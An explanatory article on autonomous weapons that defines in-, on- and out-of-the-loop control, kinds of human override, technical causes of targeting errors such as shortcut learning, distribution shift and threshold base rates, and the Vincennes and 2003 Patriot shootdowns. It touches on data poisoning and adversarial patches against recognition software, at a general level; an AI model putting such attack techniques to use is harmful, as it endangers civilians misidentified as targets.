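# Targeting errors by autonomous weapons, and when a human must be able to override them

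## What is an autonomous weapon, and what counts as overriding it?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human acting in those steps. Engaging a target means attacking it, and an engagement runs from the decision to fire to the impact. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon almost identically, as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). As A News points out in an explainer on the United Nations talks, the person who activates the weapon and sends it somewhere may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

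Such weapons existed before the public argument about "killer robots". The US Navy first installed Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles, on the USS Coral Sea in 1980, according to the Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021). The Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, dates from the early 1990s. Governments, lawyers and campaigners worry that such a weapon may attack the wrong person or object, and that nobody may be able to stop it in time. An override is any human act that blocks or ends a machine's attack. Which overrides are possible depends on when during the attack a person can act.

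### One attack, step by step

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into the target. Suppose a crew has sent one to find a truck-mounted rocket launcher on a stretch of road.

The attack begins when a sensor detects something, here a warm shape on the road. Software then tries to identify the shape by checking whether it matches a stored target profile, a set of measurements that stand for "rocket launcher". The munition tracks the match to avoid losing it among other vehicles. If there are several matches, a person or machine has to select one. The next step is the decision to attack it now. Then the weapon fires, which means a loitering munition dives or a gun shoots a burst. The last step is to assess whether the attack worked or a second one is needed.

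A person can act at any of these steps, or at none. Before launch, the crew chooses the profile and the stretch of road. During the flight, an operator with a video feed can reject the identification, pick a different truck, refuse the order to fire or, in some designs, call off the munition in mid-dive. A person who sees during the assessment that the first truck was a milk tanker can keep the next munition away from the second tanker. Mistakes also carry forward. If the software wrongly classifies the tanker as a launcher (a false positive), the tracking, selection and dive can all work perfectly and the munition will still destroy a milk tanker.

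Military planners treat this sequence as part of a longer cycle. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several armed forces' published doctrines into four phases: setting the goals, developing a list of targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the effect. Autonomous weapons operate only in the mission phase, though the decision to use force often originates in the earlier ones.

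The law places its heaviest demands on the step from identifying a target to deciding to attack it. International humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of war, gives attackers three duties. Distinction means that they may target only fighters and military objects, never civilian property or civilians who take no part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to check the target and spare civilians, including calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. So even a correctly identified target, such as a rocket launcher parked beside a crowded clinic, may be unlawful to attack at that moment. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the US position is that existing law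 already requires human judgment in these three duties.

### In, on and out of the loop

Weapons are usually classified by the human's place in the "loop", the process that leads to an attack. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces the definitions to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report. A human is in the loop if the weapon delivers force only on a human command, on the loop if the weapon selects targets and attacks under the supervision of an operator who can override it, and out of the loop if the weapon does both with no human input or interaction.

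A remotely piloted drone is a clear example of a weapon with a human in the loop. The pilot, who may be thousands of kilometres away, watches the video feed, chooses the target and releases the missile, so the drone does not fire unless the pilot acts.

Phalanx in its automatic mode is an example of a weapon with a human on the loop. The gun is a ship's last defence against missiles, and it searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, then assesses whether it has destroyed them, all by itself. The Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* also lists cease-fire among the gun's automated functions. A sailor who watches the gun and can order it to hold fire is on the loop, and the gun fires if the sailor does nothing.

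The Harpy belongs at the fully autonomous end of the range. In *HARPY NG* (2025), its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes it as a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars. IAI also advertises that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is. It flies to an area, waits for a radar to transmit and dives on the source. No person picks the radar, and if no person can call the drone back either, the human is out of the loop. IAI is selling the weapon, but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* also judges the Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition. The brochure's other phrase, "fire and forget", is weaker evidence of autonomy, because an ordinary homing missile also needs no attention after launch, even though a pilot chose the aircraft it is chasing.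 The Pentagon calls such missiles semi-autonomous because they engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a person as in the loop if the process produces no result without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by itself but they can redirect it. The paper points to an influential scale of automation on which one level has the computer act if the human approves, and the next gives the human a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Moving from the first level to the second reverses the effect of silence, so that an operator who is asleep, overloaded or cut off no longer prevents the attack but permits it. Planners are considering that change. Bloomberg reviewed US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role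 For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

A weakness of the loop terms is that whether a human is in the loop or on it depends on where one draws the loop. In DiNapoli's example, a driver who sets adaptive cruise control, steers and switches it off is in the loop of driving the car, but only on the loop of keeping the distance to the car ahead. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, argues that a human is always in the loop, since people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose the time and place. That is true of both a Harpy and a landmine, but it is too broad to be much use here, because the person who chose the time and place may know nothing about the particular truck that the weapon is about to hit. For a targeting error, the relevant loop is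 the individual attack, after activation.

Even then, the label depends on how people use a weapon as well as on its hardware. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. The arrangement can also change mid-flight. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators chose the final targets for small drones that attacked Russian airfields, but the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's radio signal. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) discusses this as "last mile targeting", the use of software to finish an attack when a weapon has only limited autonomy or has lost its link to the operator.

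### What the term leaves out

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets but leaves the order to attack to a person, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Much of the software now in the news is of this kind. According to Blanchard and Bruun, such software can flag relevant information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, and recommend actions. It can be used in several phases of the targeting cycle, long before a weapon is launched. A false positive inside an autonomous weapon can lead straight to an attack, while a false positive from a decision-support system harms someone only if a person acts on it. How much protection that person provides is an empirical question. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the distinction between the two kinds of system can blur in practice, and a person who approves every proposal without looking provides no real check.

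Mines are hard to classify. A buried pressure mine attacks without any human choosing the victim, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense's policy directive on the subject, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes them. Excluding simple mines makes sense because they have a trigger but no real target profile. The same weight sets one off whether a soldier or a farmer steps on it. It does not search for targets or distinguish one object from another, so "identifies" and "selects" hardly apply. The boundary is less clear for weapons with better sensors. A mine that compared a ship's sound with a stored recording before exploding would come close to the definition.

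The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and the older examples can attack without anyone's approval by following fixed rules. Phalanx entered service in 1980 and the Harpy about a decade later, well before modern machine learning. Fixed rules can recognise a fast object closing on a ship, or a radio signal of a known type. Blanchard and Bruun note that the main UN forum on these weapons has for that reason mostly avoided treating AI as essential to them. AI widens the range of places where weapons can operate and targets they can recognise. Designers hope to use it to build weapons that can cope with cluttered, changing surroundings and pick out individual people, where a short list of fixed rules would fail. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous in 2025, reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and engage targets.

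### Veto, abort, deactivation and limits

An override before the weapon fires is a veto. It is the most complete kind of override because it can prevent the whole attack. An operator in the loop vetoes an attack by refusing to approve it, while an operator on the loop must notice the problem and intervene before the weapon fires.

An abort comes after launch and before impact. It can still save the people at the target, but only if someone can steer the munition away. Phalanx allows no abort in this sense. At its top rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, it fires 75 shells a second and would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about twenty seconds. An order to cease fire prevents further shots but cannot stop the shells already in the air.

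IAI also makes a smaller relative of the Harpy, the Mini Harpy, which it offers with either a human in the loop or fully autonomous operation. IAI lists an "abort and re-attack capability" for the Mini Harpy, but the product page for the larger Harpy lists no such feature. Janes quotes the company's claim that operators keep control up to the last moment and can stop an attack at any stage. The Mini Harpy's equipment may explain the difference. It carries a camera as well as a radar-seeking sensor, along with long-range communications, so an operator can assess the target on video and send a command to abort. It can also circle for at least 80 minutes. The ability to attack again makes it easier to be cautious, because an operator can call off a doubtful dive without losing the weapon.

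Deactivation switches off the whole system, by command or through a built-in timer or limit. It mostly helps by preventing the next attack. If a gun has just fired on a friendly aircraft, deactivation protects any aircraft that follows. It cannot stop shells already fired, and it can stop a drone in flight only if the drone can still receive the command or its timer runs out before it strikes. The US directive requires controls with clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions.

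People can also set limits in advance, such as a boundary on the map, a time after which the weapon must stop, or a list of permitted target types. Baum and Laux treat this as a separate kind of control, which they call anticipatory. Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which acts too fast for the driver to intervene. But a person who can adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand has shaped what the car may do. The US directive similarly requires weapons to complete an engagement within a timeframe and area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions, or else end it or get further input from the operator.

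Limits are the only override that works without a radio link and at any speed, but somebody has to foresee the problem. If a crew confines a radar-hunting munition to a valley, the limit protects every civilian radar outside the valley, but not one inside it whose signal matches the stored profile. Deveraux's case that humans always control these weapons rests largely on such decisions, made before activation. These decisions matter more than the loop terms suggest, but they are still predictions about a battlefield, made before anyone has seen the target.

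Which of these overrides a weapon allows depends partly on physics and partly on choice. A gun that has seconds to stop a missile leaves little time for a human to veto each target, and nobody can abort a shell once it is fired. A slow drone leaves plenty of time for both a veto and an abort, provided that the operator can see the target and communicate with the drone. Enemy jamming can cut that link, and one response is a weapon that can operate without it, as the V2U reportedly can. Once the link is lost, nobody can call such a weapon back, and the only overrides left are the limits its crew set before launch.

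## How does a weapon come to pick the wrong target?

A munition that has lost its radio link attacks whatever matches its stored target profile. It may find a false match because the sensor delivers a bad picture, the software mislabels a good one, the stored data is old, or the enemy has deliberately caused the match. The attack can also be wrong when the label is right, for example if the soldier in the picture has surrendered. These errors need different remedies, since a better camera can't correct an old target file.

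### Bad pictures

Thermal cameras are popular for surveillance because they work in the dark, but their images can be degraded before the software analyzes them. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) traced the faults in nine public collections of thermal footage. Lenses were out of focus or produced internal reflections. A common type of uncooled sensor takes time to warm and cool, so a moving object leaves a trail. The camera then compresses readings with thousands of possible levels into 256, usually readjusting the contrast frame by frame, after which nobody can reliably recover the original temperatures.

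The same researchers trained drone detectors on thermal footage, and even the best one missed more than 40% of the drones. For an air-defence weapon, these errors are missed threats rather than false positives. Misses were more common with very small targets, cluttered city backgrounds and thermal crossover, when an object is about as warm as its background and fades from the image. The choice of training footage mattered more than the detector's size or generation.

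Misaligned sensors cause a different error, in which the weapon recognises the right object but attacks the wrong place. Many systems find an object with one sensor and aim with another. If the two are misaligned by one degree, the aim point at two kilometres is off by about 35 metres, so on a busy road the weapon would hit another vehicle. The software's confidence in its label doesn't reveal this error, because the label is correct.

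### Right answers for the wrong reason

To train modern software to recognize a rocket launcher, developers supply labelled images rather than a written description. Training adjusts a neural network until its labels match the developers' labels. The network can use anything in the images that separates one label from another, including things that have nothing to do with the launcher.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested whether networks need to see a vehicle to identify it in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which are built from radar echoes and can be taken day or night in any weather. The standard test for more than 25 years has been MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Shaya's network named 99.1% of them correctly. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles in both the training and test images, leaving only a thin frame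 of ground around the edge, a network still named 73.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A network that saw only the vehicle scored 98.5%, so the vehicle is enough for a high score. But because the ground also helps to identify the vehicle, a high score does not prove that a network relied on the vehicle itself.

The shortcut does no harm until the background changes. Shaya repeated the experiment on *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. After training on two simple scenes, the network correctly identified 96.8% of vehicles in other images from those scenes, but 22.8% in three new, more cluttered scenes. Showing it only the vehicles raised the latter figure to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading it. Shaya also tested a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, which identified only 16.8% correctly in the new scenes.

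This is a single-author preprint, and many of the errors would involve mistaking one civilian lorry for another, which matters much less than mistaking a lorry for a launcher. But the drop is too large to blame on one badly trained network, as the dataset's official baselines score between 12.9% and 33.6% on the same new scenes.

### Conditions unlike the training data

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it encounters in use, and weather is an obvious cause. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to produce overhead drone views of a city and trained a detector on clear-weather images to find pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and construction. In clear weather, 75% of its detections were correct (its precision) and it found 62% of the objects (its recall). On the hardest of three tests with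 mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves, precision fell to 16% and recall to 14%. A detector trained on snowy images did better on that test, with 44% and 26%. The images were simulated and each model learned from only 1,000 of them, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a military system trained on far more data.

Camouflage has a similar effect in real photographs. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle. They scored it by mean average precision, a measure out of 100 based on both correct labels and how well the detector places a box around each object. It scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on vehicles under branches, nets or special camouflage covers. Most of the photographs were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle was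 still plainly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. When the team used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training photographs, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9. Drawing black bars across the vehicles instead raised it to 62.6. This kind of preparation helps, provided that developers know which change to expect.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available models on military footage that none of them could have seen before. The footage comprised 3,316 frames from France and Norway, filmed from drones and from the ground. The best average precision was 29.3%, under a lenient rule that accepts a box overlapping the true one by half. Under a stricter rule, no model passed 10% for small objects seen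 from the air. Some of the low scores reflect disagreements about where to draw the box, such as whether the box around a tank should include the gun barrel. But the task was also easier than a weapon's task in the way that matters most for civilians, because the team had merged military and civilian vehicles into one class, so a model could score perfectly without telling a tank from a van.

None of these figures is an error rate for a weapon in service. Armies have training data that outsiders do not, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need it. But having data from one war is not enough. A 2026 paper by ARI, an American AI policy group, describes Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery. Maven's early training images came from the war in Afghanistan, and when the US tried to use it to monitor refugee movements in Ukraine,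 it was of little use until people gathered satellite images of Ukraine to train it on. ARI takes this from a podcast interview and gives no error rates. Gathering new data can also be slow, and the ATRNet-STAR team needed nearly two years to do it.

### Old files, silent transponders and decoys

*Stop Saying “AI”* argues that a criticism of one kind of military software need not apply to another. The background shortcut, for example, doesn't affect a Harpy, which matches radio signals, not images. But a Harpy's stored profiles can go out of date. If an army sells an old radar to a civilian airport, the radar's signal still matches the profile, and a test against the old library would count an attack on it as a success. Coordinates can go out of date too, since a warehouse that held rockets in spring may house displaced families by autumn.

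Gaps in the library can be as bad as old entries. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network had training images of 30 vehicle types from the viewing angle used in the test, but had images of the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. It correctly identified 9.0% of the images of those ten types and labelled 89.5% as one of the 30 types. When none of the 40 types had images from the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%, so adding images from that angle for only some types made the network worse at recognizing the rest. The network had no way to answer "unknown". As a simple safeguard, Shaya suggests that the system use its recorded viewing angle to check whether each candidate type has a library image from a close enough angle, and refer the image to a human analyst if one doesn't. This only works if the system can reach an analyst.

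Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment helps prevent a weapon from firing on its own side. It sends a coded radio query, and the transponder on a friendly aircraft replies with the right code. Although a correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, the lack of one is weak evidence that it is hostile, because the aircraft may be civilian, its transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code, or jamming may have blocked the exchange. If the weapon's rules treat any aircraft that doesn't reply correctly as hostile, each of these cases can produce a false positive.

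Enemies also cause errors deliberately. ARI describes two attacks on software that learns from data. In data poisoning, an adversary tampers with the training images so that the finished system consistently mislabels a kind of object, such as a civilian vehicle. In the other attack, the adversary alters the object itself. Researchers have put tape on a stop sign in a pattern that made recognition software classify it as a speed limit sign. ARI argues that people should stay involved because they can recognise tricks that software cannot. That is convincing for the stop sign, which no driver would misread, but less so for a well-made dummy tank, which is meant to fool people too.

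A dummy launcher mostly wastes the attacker's ammunition. Disguising a real launcher as a civilian lorry is more dangerous to bystanders, because the attacker may respond by broadening the target profile so that it also matches real lorries.

### When the label is right and the attack is wrong

An attack can be unlawful even when the weapon labels its target correctly, as with the launcher parked beside a clinic. The law protects a soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands, and one who is lying wounded, but both still look like soldiers in most respects. A captured launcher may now have a friendly crew. A launcher that was alone when the munition was fired may be passing a school bus by the time the munition reaches it.

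Even a weapon that identifies soldiers perfectly could attack someone who is surrendering, because that person is still a soldier. To avoid attacking the wrong target, it would also need to detect surrender, injury and the presence of civilians, and it could make errors in detecting each. Some of these are harder to detect than vehicles, because people surrender in different ways and an enemy may fake it. A soldier may also surrender or be injured, or civilians may arrive, after the weapon's last check, and then only an abort could help.

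### Where to set the threshold

Recognition software usually scores how well each object matches a target, and somebody has to choose the score above which the weapon treats an object as a target. Lowering this threshold catches more launchers, including half-hidden ones, but also causes the weapon to mistake more milk tankers for launchers. Raising it reduces those mistakes, but the weapon then misses more launchers, which can go on firing.

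Suppose that 10,000 vehicles use a road, of which 100 are launchers and 9,900 are civilian. A detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian vehicles, so it flags 95 launchers and 99 civilian vehicles. Only 49% of its flags are correct, because civilian vehicles outnumber launchers 99 to 1.

With a higher threshold, the detector might find 80% of the launchers and wrongly flag 0.1% of the other vehicles. It would then flag 80 launchers and about 10 other vehicles, so 89% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 20 launchers instead of 5.

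| Setting | Launchers on the road | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Others wrongly flagged | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 100 | 95 | 5 | 99 | 49% |
| High threshold | 100 | 80 | 20 | about 10 | 89% |
| Low threshold, fewer launchers | 10 | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | about 100 | 9% |

In general, if *p* is the share of vehicles that are launchers, *d* the share of launchers that the detector finds and *f* the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, then the share of correct flags is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In the last row of the table, the enemy withdraws 90 of its launchers, and the share of correct flags falls to 9% even though the software has not changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this a label shift, meaning that the mix of objects changes but each type looks the same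 as before. Because the mix can change, a manufacturer cannot give a single figure for how often its weapon's targets will be correct. A crew can raise the share of correct flags by confining the munition to a military road, where launchers make up more of the traffic.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A low threshold may be acceptable for a ship under missile attack in open water, since a missile the system fails to identify could sink the ship and there may be few civilians nearby. A munition over a village road needs a much higher threshold. A low threshold is also safer if a person reliably vetoes the mistakes.

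*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar recognition, lists high detection rates and few false alarms among the requirements for such systems. Changing the detection threshold improves one but worsens the other. Ngu and colleagues added rules that discard suspicious detections, for example when a pedestrian and a vehicle overlap. On their hardest test, this raised the clear-weather model's precision from 0.16 to 0.54, while recall fell only from 0.14 to 0.13. But the model was already missing 86% of the objects, and the rules cannot recover those because they only discard detections.

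### One error, many copies

Two hundred munitions running the same software share the same weaknesses, so they will normally all give the same image the same label. Human crews differ more in their mistakes. An exhausted crew might misidentify a milk tanker that another crew recognises because its gunner grew up on a dairy farm.

An average error rate can hide errors concentrated on one type of vehicle. Suppose that software wrongly flags 5% of the civilian lorries in a test. The errors may be scattered across all kinds of lorry, or they may all involve one local model of tanker that the software flags every time. The test result is 5% either way. But in a dairy district where half the lorries are that tanker, the second kind of software would wrongly flag half of all lorries.

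The number of wrong strikes is roughly the fleet's attacks per day, times the share that fall on tankers, times the days until somebody withdraws the software. If a fleet makes 200 attacks a day and one in twenty falls on a tanker, it destroys ten tankers a day, or 70 in a week. A single crew prone to the same mistake, making one attack a day, would probably hit none in that time.

Copies of the same network would often repeat an error, but not always, because distance, light and angle vary. Using a second copy to check the first still adds little, and a different network may not be an independent check either. Shaya's two networks differed in design and pretraining, but both relied on the background.

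Systematic targeting errors can take a while to notice. A loitering munition destroys its own camera when it hits, so unless somebody examines the wreck, the strike may be recorded as a destroyed launcher even if it hit something else. Developers are slow to find these errors even when they have all the images. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that they currently rely on time-consuming manual inspection of failed cases. The team tried using a model that handles both images and text to group the failures automatically. On military images it grouped them by surroundings, but the descriptions of different groups overlapped. Another option is to monitor the incoming images for signs that conditions have changed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) judges such monitors partly by their delay, during which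 a fleet of weapons would keep attacking.

When weapons all run the same software, developers who find and fix an error can update every copy, which is much easier than retraining two hundred crews.

### Do machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

People who favour autonomous weapons often argue that machines could hit fewer wrong targets than soldiers do. A machine does not get tired, frightened or angry, and it can wait for a clearer view when a commander would consider the wait too dangerous for a soldier. Deveraux cites the Pentagon's view that machines stay alert better than people on long, monotonous missions. That could plausibly reduce lapses of attention, but such lapses did not cause the errors in Shaya's experiments.

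ARI argues for a legal minimum of human involvement, but it also calls Maven the clearest available example of automated recognition "improving accuracy and reducing analyst error". It gives no error rates for analysts with or without Maven. The claim may be true, but the nearest source ARI cites can't support it, because that study dates from June 2016 and ARI says Maven began in 2017.

To show that machines err less than soldiers, researchers would have to test both on the same scenes, with the same sensors and time limits, and independent investigators would have to establish what was really there. The scenes would need a realistic mix of civilian and military objects, since the mix affects the share of chosen targets that are correct. They would also have to include places and weather absent from the training data. Researchers would need to count missed threats as well as false positives,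 because a machine can avoid every wrong strike by never firing. They should also report results for the worst conditions as well as the average. Shaya, Stein, Liezenga and Ngu all measured software alone, so their results cannot show whether machines or soldiers err less.

Such a test would also have to be large. If a detector makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the detector wrongly flags fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, a test would need about 3,000 trials on civilian vehicles without an error. Three thousand frames of the same car would not count, because the trials would not be independent. Shaya warns that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates.

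Deveraux proposes mandatory investigations of unintended attacks and a database of mishaps like the one the US military keeps for aviation safety. These would reveal fleet-wide errors sooner. Calculating an error rate would also require records of the attacks that went right and the targets the weapon declined. Someone would have to check the apparent successes, because a burnt-out milk tanker can be recorded as a launcher.

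## What happened when weapons engaged the wrong target?

The best evidence about targeting errors comes from air defence, because the loss of an aircraft prompts an inquiry, while the destruction of a civilian truck may not. Even shooting down an airliner can be reported as a success at first. The crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot one down in 1988 and reported 25 minutes later that they had destroyed an F-14 fighter. They were still describing the target as an F-14 more than nine hours after the shootdown.

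Inquiries usually find several errors behind one shootdown. A machine error is a wrong output, such as showing a missile on the screen when there is none. A human error occurs when someone has correct information but misreads it or makes the wrong decision. Errors can also arise between person and machine, when the equipment works as designed but someone misunderstands what a display means or what a command will do.

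ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Aegis and Patriot, the two American systems in these cases, among weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and attack targets without a human. In most of these cases, though, a person gave the order to fire.

### An airliner that the radar tracked correctly

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, which combines a long-range radar with computers that track aircraft and control missiles. At 06:47 GMT Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and the Iranian air force. Seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot the plane down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988),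 led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the flight from the ship's data tapes.

The tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily inside its air corridor. Its transponder replied to IFF queries in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use, and never in Mode II, which is military. The radar operators could not tell how large the aircraft was, and Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to.

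About three minutes after take-off, the sailor responsible for identification saw a Mode II reply with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his screen as it left the airport. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the area his IFF equipment was querying stayed over Bandar Abbas, because he had to move it by hand. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, with unusual atmospheric conditions carrying the signal out to the ship. If so, the sailor correctly read a genuine code from another aircraft. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen in front of the captain, William Rogers.

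Rogers told the regional commander that he intended to fire when the aircraft was 37 km away unless it turned back. The commander had no live data to check the identification, but he agreed and told Rogers to warn the aircraft first. The crew broadcast about ten warnings on distress frequencies and got no answer. The airliner's pilot, busy with the climb and with air traffic control, probably wasn't listening to those frequencies. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. At 37 km he held his fire because the ship had not detected the radar signals that a fighter might emit.

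The sailor who maintained the air picture began to report that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, although his own screen showed it climbing past 11,000 feet. By the end he was shouting. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is coming unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Fogarty also considered a more mundane explanation, that the sailor read out distances and his colleagues took them for altitudes, or that he mixed up the two figures himself. Another crew member remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet. It was at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell.

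In *The Fog of War* (2018), Samuel Cox, director of the Navy's history command, instead blames a change of track number. The airliner was number 4474 on the ship's displays at first and 4131 later. The computer reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier, so when Rogers asked about 4474, he was given accurate information about the jet rather than the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that doesn't rule out confusion over 4474. His own timeline has an operator calling up 4474 at about this time and finding an aircraft some 200 km away, flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it had been flying at about 380. Investigators could not recover what Rogers did at his console, so the tapes can neither confirm nor rule out Cox's account.

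Rogers decided to fire three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, and noted that he had been preoccupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

Several people could have stopped the attack. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence had a console that showed the altitude, but he relied on colleagues he trusted and later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them." The large screens he and Rogers were watching could not show altitude. On the nearby frigate *Sides*, Commander David Carlson judged the aircraft to be an airliner. According to Cox, Carlson kept quiet because he assumed the crew of the Aegis ship had better information.

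The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty judged that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crist thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, and gave the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense told him to withdraw. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, since the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". If Crowe was right, the crew needed little evidence to treat an aircraft as hostile. This one came from a shared airport, flew towards the ship and did not answer the radio.

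Crowe blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Cox adds that the cruiser had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters, contrary to standing orders, after its helicopter reported coming under fire. The Navy left this out of the first public version of the report. The pursuit matters for judging the time pressure because Rogers's decision to pursue had helped create that pressure.

### Patriot and the crews who trusted it

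In the Vincennes shootdown, the computer's track was right and the people were wrong, which could be read as an argument for letting the machine decide. Two shootdowns in 2003 by Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence system, are evidence against doing so.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

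On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer classified missiles partly by their flight path, and the descending Tornado met its criteria, which were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder and got no reply. The transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the pilot and navigator did not know about. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery did not have the codes for it.

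The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities* puts the time from classification to the aircraft's destruction at three minutes, including the missile's flight. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. US Central Command found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

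Commanders responded by having batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. This standing veto gave people time for a second look. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so his order removed the veto and the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White.

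The false track was a machine error, but the launch happened because the director gave a command that the system carried out in a way he didn't intend. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it judged that he had enough evidence after launch to stop the attack but had not done so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. His objection is a fair argument against blaming the director, since evidence that looks clear to a board may not have looked clear during a supposed missile attack, but it doesn't show that an abort was impossible.

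The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's record in the war. It counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy one. The board found three shortfalls:

- The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
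- Air-defence systems did not share data well, so a battery could be "very much alone".
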